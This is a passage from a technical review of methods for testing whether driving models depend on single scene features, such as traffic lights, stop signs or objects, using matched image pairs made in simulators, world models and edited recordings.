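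Manalu and colleagues erased each object from every frame and camera in which it appeared, which involved up to three cameras for one model and up to four for the other two. They left the text inputs and the ego history (the car's recent motion) unchanged. If the car had been slowing for a lorry, its recorded speed still falls when the lorry is erased, and that alone could make a model keep braking. In a car with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, the scan would also still contain the lorry's shape.

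A driving model can respond to an edited image even when its motion history is left unchanged. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, edited the front-camera image but kept the intended route and four seconds of motion history the same. In one of their examples, turning a green light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. They warn that imperfect edits may confound their results.

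They also measured how much of the variation in the model's internal features each input accounted for. The image alone accounted for 14.3%, the motion history for 24.0% and the route for 26.1%, and combinations of inputs accounted for the rest. These shares depend on the 9,000 images, two histories and three routes tested in combination, and they do not directly measure how much each input influences the path. Still, they suggest that the motion history is more than a minor detail.

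A tester can check whether the unchanged inputs are affecting the result by updating them one at a time. If the model responds more strongly to a green light when the motion history is also changed to a steady speed, the old history was weakening the response.

Changing one input alone is not always easy, as Martinez-Sanchez and Greer acknowledge in *Instructions Before Actions* (November 2026). They tested whether VLA models obey spoken driving instructions such as "turn left". They froze recordings just before a junction and gave the model each legal instruction in turn, including ones that the human driver had not followed. The gain is the percentage of these alternative instructions that the model obeys, minus the percentage that its plan would have matched with no instruction.

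At the stop line, a moving car's recent history may already favour one manoeuvre. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer therefore made a second, "parked" version of each input. They repeated the current frame throughout the image history and set the motion history to stationary. The gains, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Model | As driven | Parked |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super, after further training | +3 | +15 |
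| Qwen-Drive, after further training | +42 | +33 |
| Qwen-Drive as released, with a one-word command | +86 | +15 |

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer write that the parked condition changes both histories, so it "cannot isolate ego motion alone". Repeating one frame also freezes every other car and pedestrian in the scene. The test therefore does not establish that Alpamayo 2 Super ignores instructions when its own motion points elsewhere and obeys them more often once that motion is gone. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer add that the parked input is unlike the data the models were trained on, which could explain some of the changes, including the large drop for Qwen-Drive as released.

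They plan to change each history separately. That would isolate the inputs better, but the inputs would contradict each other, because the frames would show the junction getting closer while the speed record stayed at zero.

### Features that cannot vary alone

Geometry or the way people build things links some features together. A tester can spot such a link before editing starts if they cannot describe the planned image without mentioning a second property.

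A car's size in the image and its distance are the clearest case. Van Dijk and de Croon give two ways to work out the distance *Z* of a car from a single image:

Z = f × H / h  and  Z = f × Y / y

Here *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *H* is the car's real height and *h* is its height in the image. *Y* is the camera's height above the road and *y* is how far below the horizon the car meets the road in the image. If *f* is 1,000 pixels and the camera is 1.6 m above the road, a car 1.5 m high and 20 m away is 75 pixels tall in the image and meets the road 80 pixels below the horizon. At 40 m, these halve to 37.5 and 40 pixels.

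If a tester shrinks the car to 37.5 pixels but leaves its wheels where they were in the image, its size fits a distance of 40 m while its position fits 20 m. No full-sized car could look like that, but a car half as high and 20 m away would.

To make such conflicting images, Van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into street scenes at one to three times their original distance and changed the size, the position or both. When both changed, MonoDepth's estimates were about right. When only the position changed, the estimates still increased with distance, but they were slightly too long and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimates stayed the same. An ordinary pair with a near car and a far car could not have shown that the network ignored size. The experiment covered one network trained on one dataset, so driving models may not ignore it too.

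Colour and brightness also tend to change together, as do the colour of a traffic signal and the position of its lit lamp.

### Turning a red signal green

Changing a signal from red to green looks like a simple edit, but a real change of signal would alter much of the scene:

| Part of the input | Does it change with the light? | Result if the tester leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the lit lamp | Yes, on a standard signal | A green lamp in the place for red |
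| Other signals for the same lane | Yes | One red and one green signal for the same cars |
| Signals for crossing traffic and pedestrians | Usually | Two conflicting movements with a green light |
| Brightness of the lamp | Usually | Depends on how the tester edits the colour |
| Glow on wet road and car bodies | Yes, if visible | A red glow under a green light |
| Brake lights and movement of the queue | After a moment | Cars standing at a green light |
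| Earlier frames | Yes, unless the light has just changed | A light that turned green within the last fraction of a second |
| Other cameras that show the signal | Yes | Red in one view and green in another |
| The car's own recent speed | Often | A car slowing for a green light |
| Text that mentions the light | Yes | A description that contradicts the image |

The stop line, the junction, the map and the shape of the signal in a lidar scan all stay the same.

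The position of the lit lamp is itself a cue. *Traffic Control Signal Indications* (2026), part of the California transport department's (Caltrans) manual, requires red above yellow and yellow above green in a vertical signal, and red on the left in a horizontal one. The fixed order lets drivers with colour-deficient vision read a signal by position. A driving model could learn to do the same, so a tester who changes only the hue may see no response and wrongly conclude that the model ignores the signal. To find out whether the model uses hue or position, the tester can make all four combinations of the two, including green at the top and red at the bottom. For most purposes, it is enough to define the feature as the state of the signal and change hue and position together.

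*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automatically changes the colour of traffic lights in images to test traffic-light detectors. It cuts the signal out of the image, changes its hue, turns it upside down so that the red lamp stays at the top, and blends it back in. It also swaps red and green on all the other signals in the image, so that signals that agreed before still agree. This matters in California, where the state's manual requires at least two signals for each movement at a junction.

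This design is sensible for a detector, but a planner may need a different one. If the signal for going straight is red and the one for turning left is green, swapping both allows the car to go straight but also forbids it from turning left. Lu and colleagues judged 27.9% of the tool's images unnatural, although that figure covers all twelve of its edits, including rain and fog.

Brightness is easier to miss because both lamps look fully lit. The usual formula for luminance, the physical quantity behind perceived brightness, uses weights from ITU's *Parameter values for the HDTV standards for production and international programme exchange* (2015), a standard of the International Telecommunication Union that engineers call Rec. 709:

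Y = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

*R*, *G* and *B* are the amounts of red, green and blue light, each from 0 to 1. Pure screen red has a luminance of 0.2126 and pure screen green has 0.7152, about 3.4 times as much. A tester who changes the lamp from red to green also makes it much brighter, and a model that reacts to bright spots might respond to the added brightness.

To match the red's luminance, the green needs about 30% of its full light. Imatest, a company that makes image-testing software, explains that luminance is calculated from linear values, whereas image files normally store values on a curve. On the common sRGB curve, 30% of full light is a pixel value of about 148 on the scale from 0 to 255. Taking 30% of 255 instead gives 76, which is only about a quarter as luminous as the red.

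Equal luminance is not always the right target, because real signal lamps do not follow the screen ratio. One manufacturer's 12-inch modules have minimum intensities of 365 candela for red and 475 for green, a ratio of 1.3. A green lamp dimmed to match pure red might look broken. The tester can instead copy the brightness of real green signals in the same dataset, then separately brighten the red lamp by the same amount. If brightening the red lamp does not change the model's plan, brightness alone probably does not explain its response to green.

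### Direct and total effects

The tester now has to decide how many of the changes in the table to make. One option is to change only the signal and leave the queue, the brake lights and the car's own speed as they were. This tests the effect of the signal alone, but the resulting scene may never occur in reality. The other option is to change the consequences too, so that the queue moves off and the car is no longer slowing. This scene is plausible, but comparing it with the original tests the signal and its consequences together.

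Statisticians face the same choice with medicines. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches, so that patients also take aspirin, which may affect the disease. The total effect of the drug includes whatever the extra aspirin does. The direct effect leaves that out by holding the aspirin fixed. In the traffic case, the light takes the place of the drug and the queue takes the place of the aspirin. If *f*(light, *z*) is the braking the model plans, and *z* stands for everything the light affects on the road, then:

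total effect = E[ f(green, z under green) ] − E[ f(red, z under red) ]

natural direct effect = E[ f(green, z under red) ] − E[ f(red, z under red) ]

controlled direct effect = E[ f(green, chosen z) ] − E[ f(red, chosen z) ]

Editing only the signal in recorded red-light scenes measures the natural direct effect, because the cars queued at the light stay in place. Changing the signal after giving every scene the same road conditions, such as no other cars, measures the controlled direct effect. Pearl notes that the natural direct effect is hard to measure in people, because it would require testing the same patients with and without a drug. This problem does not arise with a driving model, because a tester can run it on both versions of the same scene.

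Suppose a model plans 1 m/s² of braking for a red light and another 2 m/s² for a stationary car ahead, so it plans 3 m/s² in a scene with both. Turning only the light green lowers this to 2 m/s², so the direct effect is −1 m/s². If the car ahead also drives off, the planned braking falls to zero and the total effect is −3 m/s². Reporting −3 m/s² as the model's response to the light would make the light look three times as important as it is.

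The direct effect can also depend on what the tester holds fixed. A different model might plan to brake at 3 m/s² if there is a red light, a stationary car, or both. If both images contain a stationary car, changing the light has no effect, but on an empty road the same change lowers the planned braking by 3 m/s².

The tester needs a direct effect to find out whether the model uses the signal at all. The total effect is more useful for predicting how differently the car will drive at green lights and red ones, because on the road the queue and the car's speed will change too. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* about methods that divide a prediction among its input features. They argue that whether to respect the correlations between features or break them depends on what the explanation is for.

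Changing a feature should also change its effects, but not things that usually appear with it but aren't caused by it. When a light turns green, the queue moves but the stop line stays, because the line and the signal occur together as parts of a junction. Similarly, in Pan and Bareinboim's portraits, making someone older should affect their hair colour but not their gender.

A tester who knows the causal links between the features of a scene still has to choose some details of the edited image. Pan and Bareinboim prove that labelled images alone almost never determine what the edited image should be, and that knowing the causal links as well is still not enough. For example, a tester may know that a green light releases the queue but not how far the first car should have moved. The car will be further along five seconds after the change than one second after, so the tester has to pick a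 moment and report it.

The main objection to direct tests is that impossible scenes can produce meaningless responses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a model is extrapolating when its input is unlike its training data, so a large change in its output may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the importance of the feature. This is a serious concern for a green lamp at the top of a signal, but much less so for a green light above a stationary queue, which drivers see briefly nearly every time a light turns green.

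A tester can avoid much of the conflict by choosing scenes in which the light has had few consequences yet. For example, a car alone on a dry road, 80 m from the stop line and travelling at a steady 50 km/h, needs about 48 m to stop if it brakes gently at 2 m/s². Neither a red nor a green light would have changed its speed yet, and there is no queue and no glow on the road. The light's direct and total effects are therefore nearly the same, and a model that responds to the light should still produce clearly different plans for red and green. Over a five-second plan, a car that starts braking 48 m before the line covers about 7 m less than one that drives on. However, a 12-inch lamp 80 m away is only about four pixels wide for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so the model may not be able to make out its colour.

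## Making the pair in a simulator

A simulator stores a scene as a list of objects and computes the camera images from that list. If a tester deletes a parked van, its shadow and reflection also disappear from the next image, and the kerb behind it becomes visible. This avoids many of the problems of editing a photograph. Isolating one feature is even easier when the driving model takes the list itself as input, or a simple drawing made from it.

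### ChauffeurNet's test with and without stop signs

ChauffeurNet, a driving model from Waymo, takes drawings of the scene as input (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018). A separate perception system detects the objects around the car and draws them as seen from above, at 20 cm per pixel. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians are plain boxes, and stop signs are marks on a road map. A traffic light is a shade of grey along the centre of the lane it controls, brightest for red. A tester can remove a stop sign by leaving it out of the drawing.

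Bansal and colleagues tested stop signs because the network could learn to stop without relying on them. It also receives the car's positions over the past eight seconds, and a human driver near a stop sign is usually already slowing down, so the network could learn to continue a slowdown that has already begun. When it drove by itself, it would then never stop, because nothing would start the slowdown. To discourage this, the team hid the past positions in half of the training examples.

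They then ran the finished network in 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs, and 20 with and without other vehicles, keeping other conditions constant. The network behaved correctly every time. They took this to confirm that the signs and the stopped vehicles themselves were making it stop.

For this network, the stop-sign result is good evidence of dependence, since the change introduced no shadow, repainted background or other confound. But the test is small, and a network that failed in 14% of such scenarios would have about a 5% chance of passing all 20. The verdict "correct" also doesn't measure how much the planned path changed, and removing all the other vehicles at once doesn't show which of them mattered.

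The result is much weaker evidence about a model that takes camera images as input. In a camera image, a stop sign is a red octagon with white letters, on a pole, often with a line and the word STOP on the road below. A camera model could depend on any of these features, whereas ChauffeurNet's input reduces the sign to a single mark. The test also skips perception, so even if the network passes, the car may drive through the junction without stopping when its detector misses a sign behind a branch.

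Even when a model's input is a drawing, some comparisons are impossible. ChauffeurNet's input shows a green light and a light of unknown state in the same grey, so no test of the network can distinguish them.

### Deleting one object from a list

PlanT 2.0, a planner for the CARLA simulator, takes as input a map, a route, the speed limit, and a list of each object's position, heading and type. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) deleted each object in turn from more than 80,000 CARLA scenes and measured how much the planned speed and path changed.

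This input is about as clean as any, but there was still a confound. PlanT's output depends slightly on the order of the list, so the same objects in a different order can produce a different plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured this effect and took its 99th percentile as a noise floor, which came to 2.0 m/s for speed and 1.5 m for the average path deviation. They score each object as:

R = max( change in speed / 2.0, path deviation / 1.5 )

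An object counts as relevant if R is above 1, which is a high threshold. If deleting a parked car raises the planned speed by 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) and moves the path by 0.6 m, R is 0.75 and the car counts as irrelevant, although a passenger would notice both changes. A tester looking for smaller effects could shuffle the list many times, with and without the object, and compare the average plans.

The same deletions can be used to check attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that researchers often treat as a sign of which objects matter. On straight single-lane roads, when a strict attention rule selected one object, deleting that object changed the plan enough to count only 28% of the time. The high threshold for counting a change probably explains some of this, but attention is still a poor substitute for removing the object.

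### Switching inputs off and changing their values

A simulator can also supply structured inputs alongside camera images, such as the state of the traffic lights, the obstacles and the route. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built a model for CARLA that takes these inputs and also combines data from four cameras and a lidar into one top-down set of features. They set each input to zero in turn and let the model drive. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic violations.

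| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Route | 20.64 |
| Target point | 32.64 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Camera and lidar features | 51.66 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| Earlier speeds | 93.92 |
| Map | 94.55 |
| Obstacles | 94.86 |
| Stop signs | 94.91 |
| Driving command, such as "left" | 96.61 |

The team hid inputs at random during training, so the zeros differ less from the model's training data than they otherwise would.

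Li and colleagues conclude that the map, the command, the stop signs and the obstacles are insignificant for planning, but their result doesn't support this for obstacles. The cameras and the lidar still detected every obstacle after the obstacle list was blank, so the list was redundant with the sensors. The score shows that the model can plan without the list, but it doesn't show that obstacles don't affect its planning.

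They also edited inputs instead of blanking them. When they changed a traffic light's entry from green to red, the car braked before the stop line, although the simulated lamp stayed green and visible to the cameras. The model therefore depends on the entry, but the test does not show whether it would respond to the lamp.

Changing only the route or only the target point had no significant effect, but changing both redirected the car, even towards the edge of the road. Yet blanking either one ruined the driving. A tester who only edited the route would therefore have thought it hardly mattered, while one who only blanked it would have thought it mattered more than anything else. Editing is closer to the definition of dependence because it tests whether a different value leads to a different plan, whereas blanking tests whether the model can drive without the input. However, the paper describes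 the edits in words and doesn't count how often each response occurred, so they are weaker evidence than the scores.

### Building the pair in a game engine

For a model that relies on cameras, the tester has to render both versions of the scene. CARLA does this with a game engine, software that draws three-dimensional scenes and calculates how objects move and collide. The procedure is:

1. Choose a short route with one event. The routes in Fail2Drive, the CARLA benchmark of paired routes, average 219 m, so a failure usually has one obvious occasion.
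2. Fix the route, the weather, the time of day, and the car's starting position and speed. Fix the traffic seed too, the number that determines the simulator's random choices about other road users. If the model makes random choices, fix its seed as well.
3. Copy the scenario and switch one property in the copy.
4. Load both versions, let the objects settle, and read their positions back from the simulator.
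5. Compare the first camera images of the two versions before the model acts. They should differ only where the change is visible.
6. Run the model on both versions and record its inputs, its plans and the car's motion.

The positions are worth checking because objects often don't stay where the tester puts them. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tried 23 roadside objects for one test. Seven passed every check before the simulation started, then tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road once it was running. The team also had to discard a left-turn scenario because oncoming cars that started 0.45 s apart hit each other before the test car arrived.

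The switched property can be as specific as a single road marking. For Fail2Drive, Gerstenecker and colleagues made a version of a CARLA map without one of its STOP road markings. A tester can use this version to find out whether a model relies on the marking or on the stop sign.

Their construction-site scenarios show how informative a small removal can be. The obstacle stays in the lane, and the tester takes away only some of the objects that normally announce it. The scores below combine the driving score and the success rate, and 100 is the best possible:

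| Model | What the team removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ (camera and lidar) | Main warning sign | 33.15 | 0.00 |
| SimLingo (camera only) | Main warning sign | 75.74 | 56.12 |
| PlanT 2.0 (object list) | Traffic cones | 100.00 | 0.00 |

PlanT 2.0 had the exact position of the remaining construction warning and still failed to avoid it. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than for a blocked lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer from SimLingo's smaller drop that TransFuser++ had memorised the lidar shape of the construction site. This is plausible, but the two models differ in much more than their sensors. Removing the sign from only the lidar scan, and then from only the camera image, would test this inference directly.

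A score can also hide what the model did. When the team covered stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. The model still noticed the signs, but it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counted as a violation. Only the recorded motion shows whether the car stopped too early or drove straight through.

Bulat and colleagues varied the type of object and kept its position fixed. They placed 14 objects, one at a time, half a metre into a lane with about 8 m of free road. A model called TFv6 passed twelve of them in every run but did not pass a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each. The objects also differ in size and shape, so the test cannot show which property made the car stop. The model failed to pass in only four of 42 runs, so the team asks for more samples.

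### How closed-loop runs drift apart

Once the model acts differently in one run of a closed-loop pair, the two runs drift apart quickly. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s in both runs and the model brakes at 2 m/s² in one of them. The car's positions in the two runs then differ by ½ × 2 × t², which is 1 m after one second, 4 m after two and 16 m after four. By then the cameras show noticeably different views, and other road users have begun to react. The driver behind may have slowed down in one run, and a waiting car may have turned into the gap.

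Two runs can diverge even if the tester changes nothing. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same traffic seed, and each run got a driving score of either 53.7 or 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics calculations diverged. If a matched pair had produced those two scores, the tester might have attributed the 21.5-point difference to the feature.

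The easiest remedy is to compare only about the first second. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for this length. Human drivers take roughly one second to notice something and respond, so the surrounding traffic has little time to react to the change. But one second of driving rarely shows whether the car would have entered the junction, and it can miss a late response, such as one to a sign that is too small to read at first. The model's plan helps with both problems because a plan made in the first second usually covers several more.

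Another remedy is to replay the other road users, so that they move identically in both runs whatever the test car does. Bansal and colleagues tested ChauffeurNet this way, replaying the other vehicles and the traffic lights from recorded drives. But replayed drivers cannot react to the test car. If the test car brakes as above and a replayed car is following 15 m behind at a steady 10 m/s, they collide after about 3.9 seconds. A real driver would have braked, so the tester should not count that crash against the model.

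Even with replay, the test car's own viewpoint can drift between the two runs. The tester can prevent this by also moving the test car along the same scripted path in both runs and only recording what the model plans at each step, but this makes the test open-loop.

The remaining option is to accept the drift and repeat the pair over many seeds, so that chance differences average out. This preserves the real consequences of the model's actions, but it takes a lot of computing time. Bulat and colleagues needed about 220 hours on one graphics processor to run seven models at three seeds per scenario, and the uncertainty ranges of similar models still often overlapped. Ten seeds would take more than 700 hours.

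### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

Game-engine images look artificial, so some simulators start from real recordings. Software fits a 3D model to the recorded images and can then render the street from nearby viewpoints. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) notes that some closed-loop simulators insert road users into such scenes or re-render those already there. NeuroNCAP, for example, stages near-collisions in these reconstructed scenes.

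Reconstructing a real street from camera recordings lets the tester keep the street fixed and add or move one car. However, the reconstruction usually stores light and shade as part of each surface's colour, so when the tester removes a recorded car, its shadow can stay on the road, as it can in an edited photograph. The software also has no data for surfaces that the cameras never recorded.

Waymo and NVIDIA both say that reconstructed scenes break down or become inconsistent far from the recorded route. Both were presenting a competing technology, but the limit follows from how reconstruction works. It matters less for a single-feature test than for general simulation, because the first seconds of a pair stay close to the recorded path. Bulat and colleagues give two other reasons for staying with CARLA: reconstructed scenes cost too much to run many times, and nobody has yet worked out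 how to certify their geometry, such as the exact width of a gap.

### Scenes generated by world models

A driving world model is a network trained on large amounts of video to generate the next camera frames from earlier frames and the car's action. It can produce scenes that nobody recorded, but to make a matched pair, it must generate the same scene twice with only one difference.

Waymo (2026) describes a world model that produces both camera images and lidar scans. Engineers can control it through the car's actions, text, and a scene layout that includes the road, the other road users and the state of the traffic signals. In principle, a tester could change a signal from red to green and leave the rest of the layout alone. Waymo's evidence is a set of demonstration videos, including videos of one street at different times of day and in different weather. Waymo reports no measurement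 of what else changes between two versions of a scene.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model that generates video from a first camera image, a text prompt, its own earlier frames, and a drawn layout with lane lines, stop lines and boxes for road users. The text prompt is meant to change the weather, lighting or time of day without altering the geometry. A tester could also delete one box from the layout. But a box specifies only where a car is and which way it faces, so the network has to fill in the car's colour and whether its brake lights are on. Signs and signals are grey in NVIDIA's example layout, so it does not show which lamp is lit.

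The text prompt could also change more than the tester intends. NVIDIA trained the model with captions that describe the scenery, weather, traffic and driving together. If snowy captions often mention slow traffic, a prompt for snow may alter the traffic too, unless the layout prevents it. The report's prominent results cover speed, such as 68 frames per second from one camera, and the collision rate of a driving model derived from OmniDreams, which collided in 4.2% of tests, compared with 6.9% for an earlier NVIDIA model. These results don't show that one property can change alone.

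Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) lists inpainting, which edits selected parts of a video, among its world model's abilities. Inpainting suits a matched pair better than generating both videos from scratch, because the edit has a defined area. The tester would still have to check that the pixels outside that area match and that the filled area contains only the intended change.

Zhang and colleagues studied a closely related problem by changing the test car's action rather than a visual feature, and checking whether two world models from 2024, Vista and DrivingWorld, preserved the rest of the scene. In one type of case, a car emerges from a side street. The models received only the frames before that car appeared, and had to generate the next second with the test car accelerating or braking.

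CARLA can run the same scripted world again, so the team had an exact answer to compare with. They called this replay P, and made another version, U, in which the event never happens. For each generated video Y, they calculated Δ(Y), its similarity to P minus its similarity to U, and then:

recovered fraction = [ Δ(Y) − Δ(U) ] / [ Δ(P) − Δ(U) ]

A value of 1 means the video matches the true replay as well as the replay matches itself, and 0 means it looks like the version without the event. Across 186 cases, Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31 on one of two similarity measures. In the side-street cases they scored 0.29 and 0.25, so the car was mostly missing.

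The opening frames contain no sign of the hidden car, so a better video generator would not solve this by itself. The model has to be given information about the car. When Zhang and colleagues projected the later recorded frames into the new viewpoint and let the world models fill the gaps, the overall scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

The same thing could spoil a traffic-light test. If a tester generates red and green versions from the same opening frames, a car may pull out in one and not in the other. This is less likely with models that take a layout, because the tester can specify every road user's path in both versions, though the road users' appearance can still vary. Generating each version several times with different random seeds would show how much the driving model's plan changes because of this variation alone.

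A game engine is the safest choice for testing one feature, although its images are less realistic. World models are more useful for changes that a game engine renders badly, such as heavy snow, provided that the tester measures what else changed.

### Whether the response carries over to real images

A simulator test can mislead, because a model may respond to a rendered traffic light but not to a real one, or the reverse. The risk depends on which images the model was trained on. Many of the models that researchers test in CARLA were also trained there, so the test is valid for them, but they aren't the models on public roads. CARLA's images may be unlike the training data of a model trained on real video, so if that model doesn't respond to a rendered light, the rendering may be the cause.

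Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads, and they do not claim that their results transfer directly. Calling it necessary seems too strong for models trained on real images, which could fail in CARLA just because everything looks artificial.

The gap is smaller for a model like ChauffeurNet, because a simulator and a real perception system can produce the same kind of drawing for it to take as input. Bansal and colleagues report that the network behaved in a real car as it had in simulation, including at stop signs. They support this with videos rather than a count, and they did not repeat the with-and-without test on the road.

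A more direct way to measure the gap is to rebuild rendered scenes in the real world. Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*. They tested a BMW prototype that describes the inside of a car, not a driving model. They recreated 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle, with luggage, phones and a baby doll, and asked the system about twelve features of each scene. Its answers were either right in both versions or wrong in both 89% of the time. Most of the disagreement involved luggage behind the seats and dark seat belts on black shirts.

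High agreement is easy to reach when most answers are right, so the 89% is less reassuring than it sounds. If a system were right 93% of the time in each setting, and its mistakes in one were unrelated to its mistakes in the other, its answers would still match 87% of the time (0.93² + 0.07²).

The team also tried to make the rendered images more realistic. Transferring the visual style of a real photograph to them raised the agreement by 2.6%. Generative image editors did worse because they sometimes moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera's viewpoint. Restyling both images in a matched pair with such an editor could therefore add a new confound.

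For a single-feature test, the agreement between individual outputs is not quite the right measure anyway. What needs to carry over is the effect of the feature:

gap in effect = (simulated output with F − simulated output without F) − (real output with F − real output without F)

Suppose a model plans to brake at 2.0 m/s² for a rendered red light and 0.4 m/s² for a rendered green one, but at 1.5 and 0 m/s² for real ones. The planned braking is 0.4 to 0.5 m/s² harder in simulation, but the effect of the light is nearly the same, at 1.6 m/s² in simulation and 1.5 m/s² in reality. A model could also have similar average braking in both settings but respond to the light in only one of them. To measure how much the effect differs between simulation and reality, the tester needs at least a few real pairs that vary the same feature, alongside the simulated ones.

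## Making the pair by editing recorded camera images

A tester can make a pair from recorded driving by changing one thing in the camera images and leaving the rest of the recording alone, so the street, the light and the camera are all real. Modern editing tools can produce images that look like untouched photographs, but they often change more than the user asked for, or less, and people cannot see every such change.

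In an October 2026 study, Manalu and colleagues used this method on three VLA models: AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 and Alpamayo-R1. They removed the object that the model gave as its reason, then checked whether the reasoning and the path changed.

### The procedure

1. Choose a scene and an object. If a model wrote that it was moving right because of a stopped truck, Manalu and colleagues removed the truck. They skipped reasons that did not refer to a single physical object.
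2. Find the object in the image. A detector that accepts free text can take the phrase "stopped truck" and draw a box around the truck in the first frame that shows it.
3. Make a mask, which marks the exact pixels that belong to the object. A segmentation network does this from the box.
4. Carry the mask through the recording. A video segmentation network follows the object from frame to frame. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every camera that shows the object, then correct the masks by hand.
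5. Remove or alter the object in every masked image.
6. Inspect the edited images, and discard the pair if the edit has failed.
7. Put the original and edited images through the same processing, with the same camera order, timestamps, resizing, ego history and driving instruction.
8. Run the model on both versions with the same random seed and compare the outputs. Manalu and colleagues used three seeds.

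Choosing the object from the model's own reasoning would miss anything the model may depend on that does not appear in that reasoning, such as a parked car. The team had considered DriveLM, a dataset with written notes on the important objects in each scene. But most of its scenes had no single removable object that would be a model's stated reason, so they used real recordings from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

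Each object requires edits to several images, so the number of edits grows quickly. The team made 1,332 masks for the 157 objects named in Alpamayo-1.5's output, 1,403 for the 164 in Alpamayo-R1's, and 511 for the 104 in AutoVLA's. That is eight or nine images per object for the Alpamayo models and about five for AutoVLA. One bad image can spoil a pair. If 5% of edited images had a visible flaw and the flaws occurred at random, about a third of objects with eight images would have at least one flawed image (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34).

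The identical processing in step 7 should start with the image files. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise photographs edited with Nano-Banana, a Google editor that follows written instructions. Nano-Banana saves PNG files in a few fixed sizes, whereas the original photographs were JPEG files in many sizes, so a network could have told them apart without finding the edit. The team resampled and compressed both kinds in nearly the same way to remove these clues. A driving model trained on compressed camera frames might also respond to a change in compression, so a tester should save both versions in the same format and quality.

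### What each kind of edit leaves behind

| Method | What it does | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blacking out | Sets the masked pixels to black | A dark patch in the object's shape, and the object's shadow |
| Blurring | Averages each pixel with its neighbours | The object's colour, brightness and position |
| Pasting | Copies in an object or a piece of background from another image | A seam, different image noise, and often an object with no shadow |
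| Inpainting | Fills the mask with generated background | Invented details, often the old shadow, and faint changes outside the mask |
| Text-instructed editing | Generates the whole image again from the original and a sentence | Faint changes everywhere, and sometimes visible changes to other objects |

Blacking out and blurring are easy and change only the chosen area, but neither fully removes the object. A black patch in the shape of a truck still blocks the same part of the lane, and a model might steer around it as it would around the truck. Blurring a red lamp 10 pixels wide over an area 30 pixels wide makes the red about a ninth as strong, but the total red light stays the same. These edits can show whether a model uses anything in that part of the image, but they are poor tests of whether it responds to the truck or the lamp in particular.

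Pasting suits tests that add an object. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention*, note that copied and pasted objects typically lack shadows and reflections. This can ruin a test because a network may fail to detect an object with no shadow, as MonoDepth did with the pasted fridge. When Zhao and colleagues made composite images, they copied each object along with its shadow and sorted the objects into eight groups by shadow direction. A tester can also copy objects with their shadows and choose one whose shadow falls in the same direction as the other shadows in the street.

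General inpainting tools, the obvious choice for removing an object, often do it badly. Zhao and colleagues found that they often put a new object in the gap and leave the old one's shadow on the ground. *OmniEraser* (2025) reports that they can also leave artifacts in the shape of the removed object.

Many inpainting tools also alter the part of the image they are supposed to keep. They compress the whole image into a smaller grid of numbers, generate the missing part there, and then rebuild the whole image from the grid, which loses some fine texture everywhere. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) attribute 97% of the measured change in background texture to this compression and rebuilding. They remedy it by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask.

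If the mask covers only the truck, copying the original pixels back outside the mask restores the truck's shadow, even if the tool had removed it. The tester therefore has to mask the shadow too.

Text-instructed editors are the easiest to use because they don't need a mask, but they regenerate the whole image. If the editor moves the kerb by a few pixels, the tester can't fix this by copying the original surroundings back, because the edges won't line up. Editing the pixels directly is safer for a small colour change, such as in a traffic light.

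### Choosing a removal tool

Manalu and colleagues compared three removal tools. DiffuEraser works on video, while RORem and ObjectClear work on single images. Five people rated a sample of 100 edited outputs from one to five. They first judged how realistic the edited image looked on its own, then saw it beside the original and answered three more questions. The mean ratings were:

| Question | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
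|---|---|---|---|
| Does the edited image look real? | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Is the object gone and the background well rebuilt? | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Are its shadow, reflection and glare gone? | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
| Is the rest of the image intact? | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |
| Average | 3.40 | 3.65 | 4.61 |

ObjectClear's lead over RORem was largest for shadows and glare, at 1.23 points. This matters more for testing a driving model than for ordinary photo editing, because the model can respond to a leftover shadow as if the removed car were still there.

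Zhao and colleagues built ObjectClear to remove such traces. They used a fixed camera to photograph 2,878 scenes with and without one object. Subtracting one photograph from the other reveals the object and everything it affected, including its shadow and reflection. They trained their network to find this area from a mask that covers only the object. ObjectClear generates new pixels there and blends the original pixels back in elsewhere.

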